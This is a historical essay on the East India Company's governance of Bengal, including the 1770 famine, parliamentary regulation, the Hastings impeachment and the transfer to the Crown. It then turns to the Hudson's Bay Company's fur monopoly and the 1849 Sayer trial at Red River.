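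Srivastava's evidence for a change in language is strong, but it is harder to tell how far the directors' beliefs changed. A company that feared for its property would talk about its rights whether or not it believed it was sovereign, and the peak in 1773 fits either explanation. In 1772 the directors still relied partly on their charter. Some of the ideas were also much older. In the 1680s the directors held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament extended only to England, Wales and the town of Berwick-upon-Tweed, and they told their agents to obtain Mughal grants in the company's name rather than the nation's. Since the yearly count begins in 1750, it can't show how common such claims were before Plassey. Bengal may mainly have given the company enough money and soldiers to act on an old claim.

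### Servants who worked for themselves

Directors who wanted to govern Bengal well would still have had trouble making their employees do it. Economists call this an agency problem, which arises when one person acts for another but has different interests and is hard to monitor. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, so the council in Calcutta could start a war and sign a peace before the directors could respond.

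Low pay made the problem worse. A writer, the most junior clerk, earned as little as £5 a year, and even senior merchants earned only a few dozen pounds. The company expected its servants to live on private trade within Asia, which it had long permitted. This saved the shareholders money and did limited damage while Indian rulers could still tax or punish the traders, but after Plassey no one in Bengal could easily do either. The servants' Indian agents used the company's name to force weavers and farmers to sell to them at low prices and buy from them at high ones.

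Presents were even more profitable. A parliamentary committee later counted about £2.2 million in presents from Bengal's rulers between 1757 and 1765. Each new nawab gave another round of presents, so councillors had a personal reason to replace the ruler. The directors ordered their servants to sign agreements not to take large presents, and the order reached Calcutta in January 1765. The nawab, Mir Jafar, died a few weeks later. The councillors put his son on the throne and accepted nearly £140,000 from him and his officials before signing the agreements.

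Clive made his colleagues sign when he returned that year. He also gave senior servants shares in a monopoly on the salt trade to make up for their lost income. The directors ordered an end to the monopoly, but it lasted until 1768. Even though Clive had come to stop abuses, he evidently thought he could not keep his staff honest on their salaries alone.

The directors' main sanction was dismissal, and they could use it harshly, as when they removed the whole Bengal council in 1732. Their reliance on dismissal helps explain why they fought so hard to keep control of appointments when Parliament began to intervene. But dismissal had little force against a man who had already made his fortune. He could go home, buy company stock, and vote in the elections for the directors who were supposed to judge him.

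### The famine of 1769 to 1770

Poor rains in 1768 reduced the harvest in parts of Bengal and Bihar. In 1769 the rains failed in late summer and autumn, and the main winter rice crop withered. Prices rose to many times their usual level. Most deaths came in the spring and summer of 1770, from hunger and smallpox, before better rains brought a good harvest late in the year. Bihar and the north and west of Bengal suffered most, while some eastern and southern districts of Bengal still had rice to sell.

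Warren Hastings became governor in April 1772, and that November he and his council sent the directors four years of revenue figures from the accounts at Murshidabad. W. W. Hunter, a British official who searched the company's local records, described the changes in the tax demand in *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868).

| Revenue year, from April | Tax demand | Net collection, million rupees | Relief fund at Murshidabad |
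|---|---|---|---|
| 1768–69 | Usual assessment | 15.25 | None |
| 1769–70, drought | Cut by less than 5 per cent | 13.15 | Began with about 87,000 rupees, 40,000 of them from the company |
| 1770–71, most of the deaths | Raised by 10 per cent | 14.01 | Relief continued into the summer |
| 1771–72 | Survivors also paid for neighbours who had died or fled | 15.33 after deductions | None |

Revenue collections fell by about 14 per cent in the drought year, then rose during the months when most people died. By 1771–72 the company was collecting slightly more than before the famine. Its first contribution to the relief fund was about 0.3 per cent of what it collected in either famine year. The nawab, Reza Khan and other wealthy men in Murshidabad gave the rest of the opening sum. Some relief was also given in other towns, but no recorded relief came close to the revenue collected. Shareholders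 did well in the same years, and their dividend reached 12.5 per cent in 1771.

Hastings explained that revenue had not fallen with the population because it had been "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was a tax called *najai*, which made the remaining villagers pay the share of those who had died or run away. The admission is more credible because it comes from the company's own governor in a report to his employers, but he was describing his predecessors' work and had some reason to stress how bad things were before he arrived.

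#### How many people died

Hastings estimated that at least one third of the population died. Hunter used that share to calculate about ten million deaths, assuming a population of about thirty million. Both figures are poorly supported because nobody had taken a census. Clive had told Parliament that the population was twenty million, and Srivastava repeats an estimate of only ten million taxpayers and their families in Bengal. A loss of one third could therefore mean anywhere from just over three million to ten million deaths.

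Historians also dispute the share. Rajat Datta, a historian of Bengal's rural economy, argues that early reports generalized from the worst districts to the whole province, and that many of the missing had moved away to find food. William Dalrymple, in his popular history *The Anarchy* (2019), puts the deaths at about 1.2 million.

The increase in revenue per head depends on how many people died. If a third of the people had died, the survivors were paying about half as much again per head in 1771–72 as before the famine. If far fewer had died, the increase was much smaller. The company took 14 million rupees in a year when, even on the lowest estimate, more than a million people had starved or died of disease.

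#### Drought and policy

Drought and two bad harvests would probably have led to some famine under any government of the period. But tax cuts would have left people with money to buy what rice there was, and farmers with the seed and cattle they needed for the next crop. Rice was still available in parts of the east, so money and transport could have saved lives. The company bought rice there, but much of it went to feed its troops.

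People in Bengal were already poorer before the rains failed. In May 1769 Richard Becher, the Resident at Murshidabad, told his superiors that conditions had worsened since the company took over the diwani. He blamed the pressure to raise revenue every year and tax collectors who held their posts too briefly to care about the land. His letter is useful evidence because he wrote it before the famine, so he could not have been making excuses for it.

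Reza Khan and others complained that company servants and their agents bought up grain and sold it at famine prices. The directors believed some of this, and wrote in 1771 that agents had even forced farmers to sell their seed. But no inquiry established how much rice these traders held, so their share of the blame for the famine is much less certain than that of the tax policy.

In August 1771 the directors decided to "stand forth as Duan", meaning that the company would openly manage the revenue itself. Hastings carried out the order in 1772 and moved the treasury from Murshidabad to Calcutta, which ended dual government. That same year, the company had to ask the British state for a loan. The directors also ordered Hastings to arrest Reza Khan on charges that included trading in grain during the famine. Reza Khan spent nearly two years in custody before Hastings's council cleared him,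 and the company put none of its British servants on trial over the famine.

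## How Parliament tried to control the English company, 1767 to 1874

The British government first intervened in Bengal's affairs to get a share of the revenue. Shareholders expected the diwani to make them rich, and in 1766 the company raised its dividend from 6 to 10 per cent. Ministers, who were still paying for the Seven Years' War, saw no reason for private investors to keep the proceeds of a conquest made with the help of the navy and royal troops.

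Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019) quotes a statement of the government's case. According to the statement, the state and the company both had a right to the revenue as "joint captors", but the state deserved the larger share because it had supplied more of the ships and men. Under this argument, the company should hold its share in trust for public purposes in India and the growth of trade, and never pay it out as dividends. Other leading politicians, including Charles Townshend, the chancellor of the exchequer, thought the company had the better claim.

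The government and the company left the question of ownership open and agreed on a sum. From 1767 the company had to pay the government £400,000 a year, with conditions on its dividend (Bogart 2017, *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*). Under the terms of 1769, which Ilbert summarises, the dividend could rise by one percentage point a year to 12.5 per cent. If it fell below 10 per cent, the company's payment to the government fell too. These terms applied during the Bengal famine, so a large tax cut there could have cost the British Treasury money. The Treasury also collected customs duties on the company's imports. Bogart puts these duties at about £834,000 a year around 1770, or 7.5 per cent of all government revenue.

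In March 1772 the company declared another dividend of 12.5 per cent. That June a banker named Alexander Fordyce, who had speculated in East India stock, disappeared from his office, leaving debts of £550,000. The bank failures that followed set off a crisis across Britain and into Europe, according to the historian William Dalrymple in DT Next. By July the directors were nearly £1.3 million short of what they needed for the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a large public loan could save the company.

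Bogart mainly blames the cost of war in India, and to a lesser extent the government's own charge. Four years of payments at £400,000 a year come to £1.6 million, more than the £1.4 million Parliament lent the company in 1773. The loan made the government the company's creditor as well as its regulator, and its terms limited dividends to 6 per cent until the company repaid it in 1777. To help the company earn the money, Parliament also let it ship unsold tea directly to the American colonies, which undercut colonial merchants and led to the Boston Tea Party.

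### Company money in Parliament

Accusations that the company bought politicians went back to the 1690s. In 1695 the Commons investigated a claim that it had spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament. Sir Thomas Cooke, a former governor of the company, went to the Tower of London for refusing to say where money had gone. The Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, one of the king's chief ministers, over a payment of several thousand guineas, but an important witness fled abroad and the Lords never tried him.

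By the 1770s many members of Parliament owned company stock, though it is hard to establish how many. Dalrymple's DT Next essay says around 40 per cent of the Commons did at the time of the 1772 crash, or more than 220 of its 558 members, but cites no source. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940), which drew on parliamentary lists and company records for a slightly later period, found that between 60 and 100 members usually held stock. That was 11 to 18 per cent of the House before 1801.

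This range may leave out members with closer ties to the company, such as directors, shipowners and retired officials. The Parliament of 1790 had 69 such members, and even if all of them held stock, the total would be about 30 per cent at most. The higher figure could still be right for 1772, but only if the share fell quickly afterwards.

Stockholding is also an imperfect guide to how members voted. Bogart finds from Philips's lists that members who represented the company's interests made up 9 to 15 per cent of the Commons from 1784 to 1818. They were hardly united, since in 1790 some 35 of them supported the government and 25 the opposition. But a prime minister with a modest majority could not easily do without those 35 votes.

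Few members of Parliament knew much about India. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, finds that only nineteen of those elected in 1768 had ever been there, and seven of them were company directors. Although printed information was plentiful and Parliament held its first inquiry in 1767, most members thought until about 1772 that the company should deal with its Indian problems itself.

### The Regulating Act of 1773

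North told the Commons that the Crown would govern the company's territory better than directors who were "incapable of governing it". But he faced too much opposition in Parliament and the City of London to take the territory away. Instead, as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains, the company got its loan in exchange for recognising the state's ultimate authority over its Indian lands.

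The Regulating Act put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, and named the first five men. Warren Hastings, already the governor, became governor-general. The five decided by majority vote, and the company's governments in Madras and Bombay needed their consent to make war or sign treaties, except in an emergency. The act banned senior officials from private trade and from taking presents, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India on government and revenue. It also provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta, whose judges the Crown appointed.

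The act also changed company elections in London, where men with Indian fortunes had been buying votes. A full vote now required £1,000 of stock instead of £500, and directors served for four years instead of one. Six of the 24 retired each year and had to wait a year before standing again. Philips shows that the directors got around this by recommending a "House List" each spring of the six men whose year out was ending. Shareholders almost always elected them, so in practice about thirty men took turns in the 24 seats for life. Between 1784 and 1834 only three candidates challenged the list, and all of them lost.

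The new government in Calcutta soon stopped working. Three of the councillors arrived in 1774 convinced that Hastings was corrupt, and they outvoted him for two years, until one of them died. In 1775 the Bombay government, without waiting for Calcutta's consent, made a treaty with a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, the strongest power in western India, and a long war followed.

The Supreme Court might have been the act's most useful provision for people in Bengal, since its judges did not depend on the company for their jobs. Naderah Begum, a widow from Patna, won heavy damages from the company's law officers over their handling of her husband's estate. But the court also did much to discourage complaints. In March 1775 Nandakumar, a prominent Indian official, accused Hastings before the council of taking bribes. Within weeks he was in prison on an old charge of forgery. The court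 sentenced him to death under an English law that had no equivalent in Bengal, and he was executed that August. Historians have never settled whether Hastings arranged the prosecution, but any Indian thinking of accusing a governor would have had to consider what happened to Nandakumar.

In 1781, after several clashes between the judges and the council, Parliament removed revenue matters and the official acts of the governor-general and council from the court's jurisdiction. Bengal's taxpayers therefore lost access to an independent court on revenue, the subject that affected most of them. Philips judges the Regulating Act an almost complete failure.

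### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

Charles James Fox, foreign secretary in a coalition with North, and his ally Edmund Burke proposed a much stronger remedy in November 1783. Seven commissioners would take over the company's powers for four years. Either House of Parliament could have them removed, as it could a judge. Nine assistant directors would manage the trade.

Fox then named the men, and according to Philips all sixteen were friends of his or North's, or firm supporters of the government. They would control the company's jobs in India, which opponents said would let Fox reward his followers for years, even after he left office. The bill passed the Commons easily. The directors and shareholders then allied with George III, who let peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy. The Lords defeated it in December, and the king dismissed the government.

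The new prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, let the directors keep filling the company's jobs. His India Act of 1784 set up the Board of Control, a body of six government appointees, to supervise the company's political business. The Board could read and change the directors' orders on government, war and revenue, but had no power over the company's trade. In practice its president did most of the work. For urgent or sensitive matters, the Board sent orders through a Secret Committee of three directors, who had to pass them on to India. Shareholders lost the right to overturn any decision on which the directors and the Board agreed.

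### How the Board of Control worked

Philips describes how the company and the Board handled an ordinary letter. When a report arrived from India, clerks at the company's headquarters gathered the relevant papers and drafted a reply. The chairman sent the draft informally to the Board, and he and the Board's president discussed any changes in private. The directors then approved an official draft and submitted it to the Board, which could alter it again. If the directors refused to send an order, the Board could ask a court to compel them.

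The Board changed only a small proportion of the 7,978 official drafts it received between 1793 and 1830. That proportion understates its influence, since the president had usually made his main changes at an earlier, private stage. The company's staff still did most of the thinking. About nine-tenths of the business began at the company's headquarters, and in 1833 the company had 291 clerks while the Board had 31.

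The company usually needed at least six months to prepare a reply, and the Board then kept the informal version for another three or four. By 1807 replies were two years behind. The company's leaders admitted in 1829 that instructions rarely reached India in time to affect events, and called the arrangement "a Government of checks". They argued that officials still had to report what they had done, and that a rebuke for one decision would guide the next.

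Pitt's Act declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the wish and honour of the nation. Even so, between 1798 and 1805 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, destroyed the power of Mysore in the south and took large territories from the Marathas. London recalled him once his wars became too expensive, but the company kept most of the land.

The Board also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the company. The directors filled about forty writers' posts in India a year, and a Commons committee valued each at £3,500. As a courtesy to Henry Dundas, who dominated the Board in its early years, the directors gave the Board as large a share of their appointments as the company's chairman had. Dundas also used government influence to help his preferred candidates become directors. From 1793 the company paid the Board's salaries out of Indian revenue.

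One reform did reduce the abuses that had made company servants notorious. Charles Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786 to 1793, had a new power to overrule his council. He used it to stop officials from trading privately, and he paid them well enough to live without doing so. But he distrusted Indian officials and excluded them from almost all senior posts, so Indians lost most of their remaining influence in Bengal's government.

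### The trial of Warren Hastings

Burke wanted someone to answer for what had already happened. In his speech on Fox's bill he had argued that all power over other people must ultimately serve their benefit. He called such power a trust, and said that "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". The government had also used the language of trust in 1767, mainly to claim money for the state, but Burke treated the people of India as the beneficiaries.

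Burke's answer to who could enforce the trust was weaker. He said the company had to answer to Parliament, which had given it its powers. But Indians could not elect or remove members of Parliament, so they had to rely on men like Burke to take up their complaints.

The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, so its members prosecuted him and the Lords judged the case. The trial opened on 13 February 1788 before about 170 lords. The prosecution concentrated on four sets of charges.

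- **Benares:** Hastings had demanded extra war payments from Chait Singh, the ruler of Benares, then tried to fine him about £500,000 and had him arrested. An uprising followed, and Chait Singh lost his state.
- **Awadh:** The nawab of Awadh owed the company money. Hastings pressed him to seize the treasure and lands of his mother and grandmother, the begums, although the company had guaranteed their property. Soldiers imprisoned the women's servants to force payment.
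- **Presents:** Hastings had accepted large sums from Indians.
- **Contracts:** He had given out company contracts on generous terms to win friends.

Hastings replied that he had been fighting the Marathas, Mysore and the French with an empty treasury, and had saved the company's territory. He said he had used most of the presents for the company. In his first written defence to the Commons, he also claimed that rulers in India had always held arbitrary power, and that he had inherited it. Burke dismissed this as "geographical morality", the idea that right and wrong depend on where you are. He argued that Muslim and Hindu law both limited what a ruler could do, so Hastings had broken Indian standards as well as British ones.

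Indians took almost no direct part in the proceedings. The Lords heard British officials and listened to extracts from company records, including translations of Indian letters. They insisted on an ordinary court's strict rules of evidence and refused to admit the record of Nandakumar's accusations. Company officers in India collected testimonials in which landowners and other local people praised Hastings, and the defence used them. Burke objected that people under the company's rule could hardly refuse to sign.

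The case took seven years because the Lords heard it for only a few weeks in each session. Public interest faded, and war with France made a governor who had held on to territory look more like a hero. Only 29 peers voted on 23 April 1795. They acquitted Hastings on every charge, with no more than six votes against him on any of them. The company later granted him a pension of £4,000 a year.

Burke had some personal reasons for pursuing Hastings. A close relative had worked for an Indian ruler with grievances against the company, and one of Burke's main advisers, Philip Francis, had been among the three hostile councillors and had fought a duel with Hastings. But the evidence on Benares and Awadh was serious, and Hastings's acquittal did not show that he had treated Chait Singh or the begums justly. Later governors probably took more care over money because of the trial, though Cornwallis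 also raised officials' salaries, which makes the trial's effect hard to isolate.

An impeachment also could not punish the company, which had kept much of the money that Hastings raised. DT Next quotes Edward Thurlow, who presided over the early part of the trial, as saying that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned".

### Merchants as rulers

Adam Smith doubted that punishing individuals would have helped much. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he wrote that he meant to criticise the system of government in Bengal, and that most people in the same position would have acted as the company's servants did.

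Smith argued that the company, as the ruler of Bengal, lived on taxes, so it should have wanted farmers and weavers to produce as much as possible and sell to as many buyers as possible at good prices. As a merchant, it wanted to buy Bengal's goods cheaply, which was easier if it kept other buyers away. Smith thought the company's merchants would almost always put their trading interest first. He had heard of officials with opium of their own to sell who ordered farmers to plough up poppies so that the price would rise.

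Smith did not expect shareholders to correct this. He wrote that a wealthy man might buy stock mainly for the vote, because it gave him a say in "the appointment of the plunderers of India". Such a man could gain more by finding a post for a relative than he would lose from a lower dividend. This was a good reason to doubt that the 1773 changes to company elections would improve the government of Bengal.

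Parliament eventually separated trade from government, through a series of acts that renewed the company's privileges for fixed terms.

| Charter act | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Extended the monopoly for 20 years; reserved 3,000 tons of shipping a year for other merchants' goods; required £500,000 a year for the state after a 10 per cent dividend | The company left most of the money unpaid |
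| 1813 | Opened trade with India but kept the China monopoly; asserted the Crown's sovereignty; set aside at least 100,000 rupees a year for education | The company went on governing, with private competitors |
| 1833 | Ended the company's trade; created a governor-general of India; banned exclusion from office on grounds of religion, birthplace, descent or colour | Shareholders received a guaranteed dividend from Indian revenue; almost no Indians gained senior posts |
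| 1853 | Set no end date; let the Crown appoint some directors; replaced the directors' choice of civil servants with competitive exams | Directors lost their patronage, but candidates had to sit the exams in London |

Smith's ideas influenced ministers by 1813, but Bogart gives more weight to politics and public finance. Liverpool merchants and Manchester manufacturers wanted to sell directly to India, and they and their allies sent Parliament 130 petitions. Prime minister Spencer Perceval, whose government had close links to the company, was shot dead in May 1812. After the next election, 28 per cent of company members supported the government, down from 57 per cent.

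Customs duties help explain why Parliament left the China trade closed for another twenty years. In 1810 duties on Chinese tea supplied 4.5 per cent of government revenue, while duties on the company's other goods, mostly from India, supplied 0.2 per cent. Lord Melville, the company's former regulator, argued that an inefficient monopoly was unjust to people in India as well as Britain, but the petitions that moved Parliament came from British towns.

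The 1833 act offers a rough test of Smith's theory, since the company then stopped trading. If its interests as a merchant had been the main problem, its rule should have improved a good deal. It did improve somewhat, since officials no longer had to use Bengal's taxes to buy goods for the company to sell in London. But the act guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent, which Indian taxpayers had to fund whether their harvests were good or bad. The government of India also kept a monopoly on opium. DT Next reports that narcotics brought in about a sixth of the government's revenue in the 1860s, after the company had lost power. Smith had identified a real conflict of interest, but a ruler who has given up trade can still profit from a monopoly and send the money abroad.

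### Mill's defence of the company

The philosopher John Stuart Mill joined his father in 1823, at the age of 17, in the company office that drafted letters to India. He stayed with the company for 35 years, and in 1858 he wrote its petition asking Parliament not to abolish it. He set out the petition's argument more fully in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861).

Mill thought responsibility to British voters would protect Indians very poorly. Voters knew little about India and did not suffer when it was badly governed. Ministers changed when the party in power changed, and would be tempted to use Indian affairs for political advantage at home. British settlers and merchants in India could get a hearing from newspapers and Parliament, while the people they exploited could not. Mill preferred a separate body of experienced administrators who worked only on India and kept their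 posts when governments fell, with a minister to check them.

He called rule by people responsible only to another nation despotism, and he was looking for its least harmful form. He also believed that Indians were not yet ready to govern themselves. This condescending assumption let him leave out the most obvious remedy, making officials answer to the people they ruled.

Philips supports part of Mill's case. Most presidents of the Board knew little about India and judged it by the needs of British politics, while the directors supplied the knowledge and continuity. The directors could sometimes resist a governor whom ministers supported. In 1844, against the government's wishes, they recalled Lord Ellenborough, who had annexed Sindh.

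The directors were least independent on matters of war, where Indians probably most needed them to be. Ministers could send orders through the Secret Committee without the other directors' consent. Ministers supported the 1839 invasion of Afghanistan, which ended in disaster, and Indian revenue covered most of the cost. Philips also finds that the directors had become much more submissive to the Board by 1834. Mill's petition therefore overstated the company's independence. When directors and ministers agreed, as they did on annexing Awadh in 1856, Indians had little hope of appealing successfully to any other authority in London.

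### Rebellion and transfer to the Crown

On 10 May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's army rebelled at Meerut and marched to Delhi. Many believed that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would offend both Hindus and Muslims. The revolt spread quickly because Awadh had lost its king, landowners had lost estates, and farmers resented heavy taxes. British forces had regained most of northern India by mid-1858, often with mass executions. DT Next puts the death toll in the hundreds of thousands.

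British politicians blamed the division of authority between the company and the Board, and both main parties now wanted to end it. The Government of India Act, passed on 2 August 1858, gave the company's territories, army and powers to the Crown. A secretary of state in the cabinet replaced the Board's president. He had an advisory council of fifteen members, most of whom had to have served in India. The outgoing directors chose seven of the members, so some of the same men continued to help govern India.

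The secretary of state could usually overrule this council, but he needed a majority of its votes to spend Indian revenue. He was responsible to Parliament, but his salary came from Indian revenue, so the Commons did not have to approve it each year. Parliament also lost the regular occasion for a full inquiry that each charter's expiry had provided.

Indians gained very little say in government at first. Queen Victoria's proclamation of November 1858 promised that her Indian subjects could enter public service regardless of race or religion. But the main entrance exam was still held in London, and no Indian passed it until Satyendranath Tagore did in 1863. An act of 1861 let the governor-general, now also called the viceroy, appoint people from outside the government to help make laws. The following year he chose three Indians, all princes or senior figures from princely states. They could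 discuss the bills put before them but could not question officials about spending or vote the government out. No Indian sat on the secretary of state's council in London until 1907.

The East India Company had lost its power to govern India by 1858, but it survived as a legal body to pay its shareholders' dividend. The 1833 act had guaranteed that dividend for forty years and allowed the state to buy out the stock from 1874 at £200 for every £100 held. The government did so, using a fund set aside in 1833 and money raised against Indian revenue, and the company was dissolved on 1 June 1874. *East India Company Acts of Parliament*, a guide by the family history society FIBIS, instead dates the company's abolition to 1858.

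## The Hudson's Bay Company and the peoples of Rupert's Land, 1670 to 1870

Parliament took India from the East India Company in 1858, but the HBC negotiated a price for Rupert's Land in 1869. The HBC had nominally governed more than a third of present-day Canada for two centuries, though for most of that time it controlled little beyond its own forts. Its power over Indigenous peoples depended mainly on whether they could sell their furs to someone else.

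### What the king granted

The Hudson's Bay Company's charter gave it "the sole Trade and Commerce" of all the waters inside Hudson Strait, together with the surrounding lands. Nobody in London knew how far inland the rivers ran. The company later claimed everything that drained into the bay, about 3.9 million square kilometres, where Cree, Assiniboine, Anishinaabe, Dene, Inuit and other peoples lived. It held this land from the king as if it were an English freehold, on the same terms as land in his manor of East Greenwich, in Kent.

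The charter mentions "Natives" as people only the company may trade with, never as owners of the land. Since the monopoly bound only the king's subjects, a Cree hunter could sell to the French without breaking English law. This limit caused trouble in the 1840s, when the company had to say whether the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, counted as subjects.

The company's early laws were mostly regulations for its own staff, and it held only three recorded trials before the nineteenth century. In one, at York Factory in 1715, the court convicted Thomas Butler of theft, slander and fornication with a Native woman.

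Moore notes that Parliament revised the charter in 1690. The revision confirmed the company's privileges for only seven years, but after that the company carried on under the king's grant. History Today's *Hudson's Bay Company* observes that the HBC never had the EIC's financial power or its lobby in Parliament. It also had much less money to offer a government in debt, which is probably one reason ministers left it alone for so long.

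### Traders with a choice of buyers

For its first century the company kept a few posts on the shores of Hudson Bay and James Bay and waited for Indigenous traders to bring furs there. French traders meanwhile travelled into the interior and bought furs where people trapped them. French forces also captured most of the company's posts in the wars before 1713. The company did not open its first important western inland post, Cumberland House, until 1774.

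The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the company's account books to measure how this competition affected fur prices. Their price index tracks how much in European goods Indigenous traders received for their furs. At Fort Albany, on James Bay, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. It rose to 81 in 1732, when an important French trader, La Vérendrye, entered the region. At York Factory, farther north-west, the index jumped in 1738, the year he set up a post in that area.

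Carlos and Lewis attribute the increases to both French competition and higher fur prices in Europe. The dates suggest that competition mattered more at first. A beaver pelt sold for about 5 shillings in London until 1722 and usually for 7 or more after that, but the company passed on little of this rise until the French arrived, nine years later at Fort Albany and fifteen years later at York Factory.

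The company kept its accounts in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver pelt. A blanket cost seven made beaver at York Factory, and a gallon of brandy cost four. The company encouraged its post managers to get better terms than these official prices but let them offer more when the French were near. A review in Commonplace notes that managers had to explain any departure from the price list in their yearly report to London. The directors therefore knew from these reports what competition was costing them.

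Indigenous traders were demanding customers. In 1740 they spent 44 per cent of their earnings at York Factory on guns, powder, knives and other working goods. They spent less than half as much on brandy as on tobacco, and Carlos and Lewis calculate that the brandy came to no more than ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region. The same people spent at least three-quarters of their working time on hunting, gathering and other work outside the fur trade. If the company offered too little, they could sell elsewhere or trade less. The company's own men depended on them for furs and for fresh food, including fish and fowl.

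Competition raised fur prices, and Carlos and Lewis estimate that the higher prices led hunters to reduce the beaver population to about half the size needed for the largest sustainable harvest. York Factory took in an average of 55,600 beaver pelts a year in 1730 and 1731, but only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Hunters had limited reason to spare animals for the next year, because custom allowed outsiders to take beaver for food on another group's land. The company later defended its monopoly partly as a way to protect the beaver.

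### Monopoly after 1821

From the 1780s the HBC's main competitor was the North West Company of Montreal. The rivalry turned violent after 1811, when the HBC granted a large tract around the Red River to one of its shareholders, the Earl of Selkirk, for a colony of Scottish settlers. In 1816 Métis who were allied with the North West Company killed the colony's governor and about twenty of his men at Seven Oaks, near present-day Winnipeg. To end the fighting, British ministers pressed the two companies to merge, which they did in 1821.

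The Crown then gave the merged company a 21-year licence to trade, without British competitors, in the territory beyond Rupert's Land as far as the Pacific. The government renewed it in 1838 for another 21 years. Unlike the charter, the licence imposed some duties towards Indigenous peoples. The company had to propose rules for reducing the sale of liquor to them and for their "moral and religious improvement". But the company reported on its own performance, and Indigenous peoples had no way to dispute its reports.

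Carlos and Lewis describe the company as a monopsony, or sole buyer, from 1821 until the late 1840s. George Simpson, who ran its North American operations for most of this period, wrote to a director in London in 1822 that Indigenous people should be "ruled with a rod of iron" and made to feel their dependence on the company. He proposed refusing credit and ammunition to forest hunters who did not bring in enough furs. He admitted that the company could not coerce people on the plains this way, because they could live on buffalo and go back to hunting with bows.

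Credit tied trappers more closely to the company, which gave them goods in advance or a balance in its books instead of cash. As eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* points out, trappers had to buy goods where they sold their furs and could not compare prices elsewhere. The company did not pay Indigenous people in cash until the late nineteenth century, when railways brought other traders closer.

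The monopoly also had some benefits for the people subject to it. The company reduced or ended the liquor trade in much of the north and tried to limit beaver hunting in depleted districts. But it continued to supply liquor on parts of the plains where American traders also offered it, which suggests that it gave up liquor mainly where it would lose little trade by doing so.

### The court at Red River

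The Red River colony grew into a settlement of several thousand people, mostly Métis. The company bought it back from Selkirk's family in the 1830s and appointed a governor and a council, the Council of Assiniboia, to run it. In 1839 it added a professional judge called the recorder. Simpson recruited Adam Thom, a lawyer and journalist from Montreal, for the post, and the company paid Thom £700 a year.

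The Manitoba Historical Society's *Memorable Manitobans* gives a harsh account of Thom. He spoke almost no French, in a colony where many people spoke little else, and saw himself as the company's advocate. When one of his servants sued him in 1843, he heard the case himself and then refused to enforce the jury's verdict against him. In 1845 his court hanged an Indigenous man, although an act of Parliament required it to send capital cases to Canada for trial.

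The court still had some merit. It used local juries, and many settlers willingly brought ordinary disputes over debts and property to it. The company had few soldiers or police, so it could enforce only judgments that most of the colony would tolerate. This gave the inhabitants some influence in practice, but they could not vote for the council and had no say in who became judge.

The monopoly was the hardest thing to enforce. From 1844 an American trader, Norman Kittson, bought furs at Pembina, just south of the border and a few days' travel from Red River. In 1845 James Sinclair, a Métis merchant, and his associates asked the colony's governor whether Métis had a right to trade in furs. He replied that they had the same rights as other British subjects, which meant the charter barred them from the trade.

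### Isbister's petition of 1847

Sinclair took the complaint to London. Cherney's *The rumblings that created a stir in England* describes a petition of February 1847 that accused the company of governing badly and denying people the right to take their furs to the best market. The Manitoba Historical Society puts the number of petitioners at 1,000. Sinclair gave the petition to Alexander Isbister, a former company employee living in London, who was born at Cumberland House and had a Cree grandmother.

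Isbister led a deputation that presented a statement of grievances to the colonial secretary, Earl Grey. According to a summary on Electric Canadian, the deputation accused the company of amassing "a princely revenue" at the expense of Indigenous people. It also accused the company of paying little for furs, punishing people for trading with others, breaking its promises about liquor and ignoring growing need in the territory.

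Grey asked for details and wrote to three officials for their views. The company had appointed one of them, the governor of the Red River colony, and another, Sir John Pelly, was its head in London. The third, Lord Elgin, the governor-general of Canada, was independent but more than a thousand miles from the places concerned.

Pelly replied that illegal traders were behind the petition and were using Métis rights to attack the monopoly. The University of Saskatchewan's *Early Legal Recognition Of Metis Rights* records that Isbister, in answer, accepted that the Métis were distinct from First Nations but argued that they still had the rights of an Indigenous people. Pelly may have been right about who had organised the petition, since Sinclair was a merchant with furs to sell. But the complaint about prices could still be true, because trappers and private traders both stood to gain from a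 second buyer.

In July 1848, the Earl of Lincoln asked in the Commons whether the government had appointed a commission to look into the complaints, and whether the colonial secretary, Grey, had granted Vancouver Island to the company (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 July 1848 vol 100 cc469-70*). The Crown made that grant in January 1849. Grey meanwhile ruled that the petition had no foundation and took no further action, and the company continued to search for and seize furs.

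### The Sayer trial of 1849

The company's next attempt to enforce its monopoly went badly. Its chief officer at Red River, John Ballenden, had Pierre-Guillaume Sayer and three other Métis arrested for illegal trading. The case came to trial on 17 May 1849, Ascension Day, when many Catholic Métis had already gathered for church. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that 300 armed men assembled outside the court, led by a committee that included Louis Riel, whose son of the same name led the resistance of 1869. Most of the regular soldiers stationed in the colony had left the year before.

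Sinclair acted as Sayer's counsel. Thom sat on the bench with the colony's governor and three councillors, according to the Gabriel Dumont Institute's *The Sayer Trial at Red River 1849*. One of the councillors, Cuthbert Grant, had led the Métis at Seven Oaks, and the company had later paid him to stop illegal trading. The jury had seven English speakers and five French speakers.

Sayer admitted exchanging furs but said he had only traded presents with relatives, as was the Indigenous custom. The jury found him guilty but recommended mercy because he had sincerely believed that Métis could trade freely. Ballenden agreed to let him go. The crowd outside took this as the end of the monopoly and shouted "Le commerce est libre!"

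They were right in practice. The company never again prosecuted anyone at Red River for trading in furs and began to compete on price instead. But the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains notes that the monopoly did not legally expire until the territory was transferred to Canada some twenty years later.

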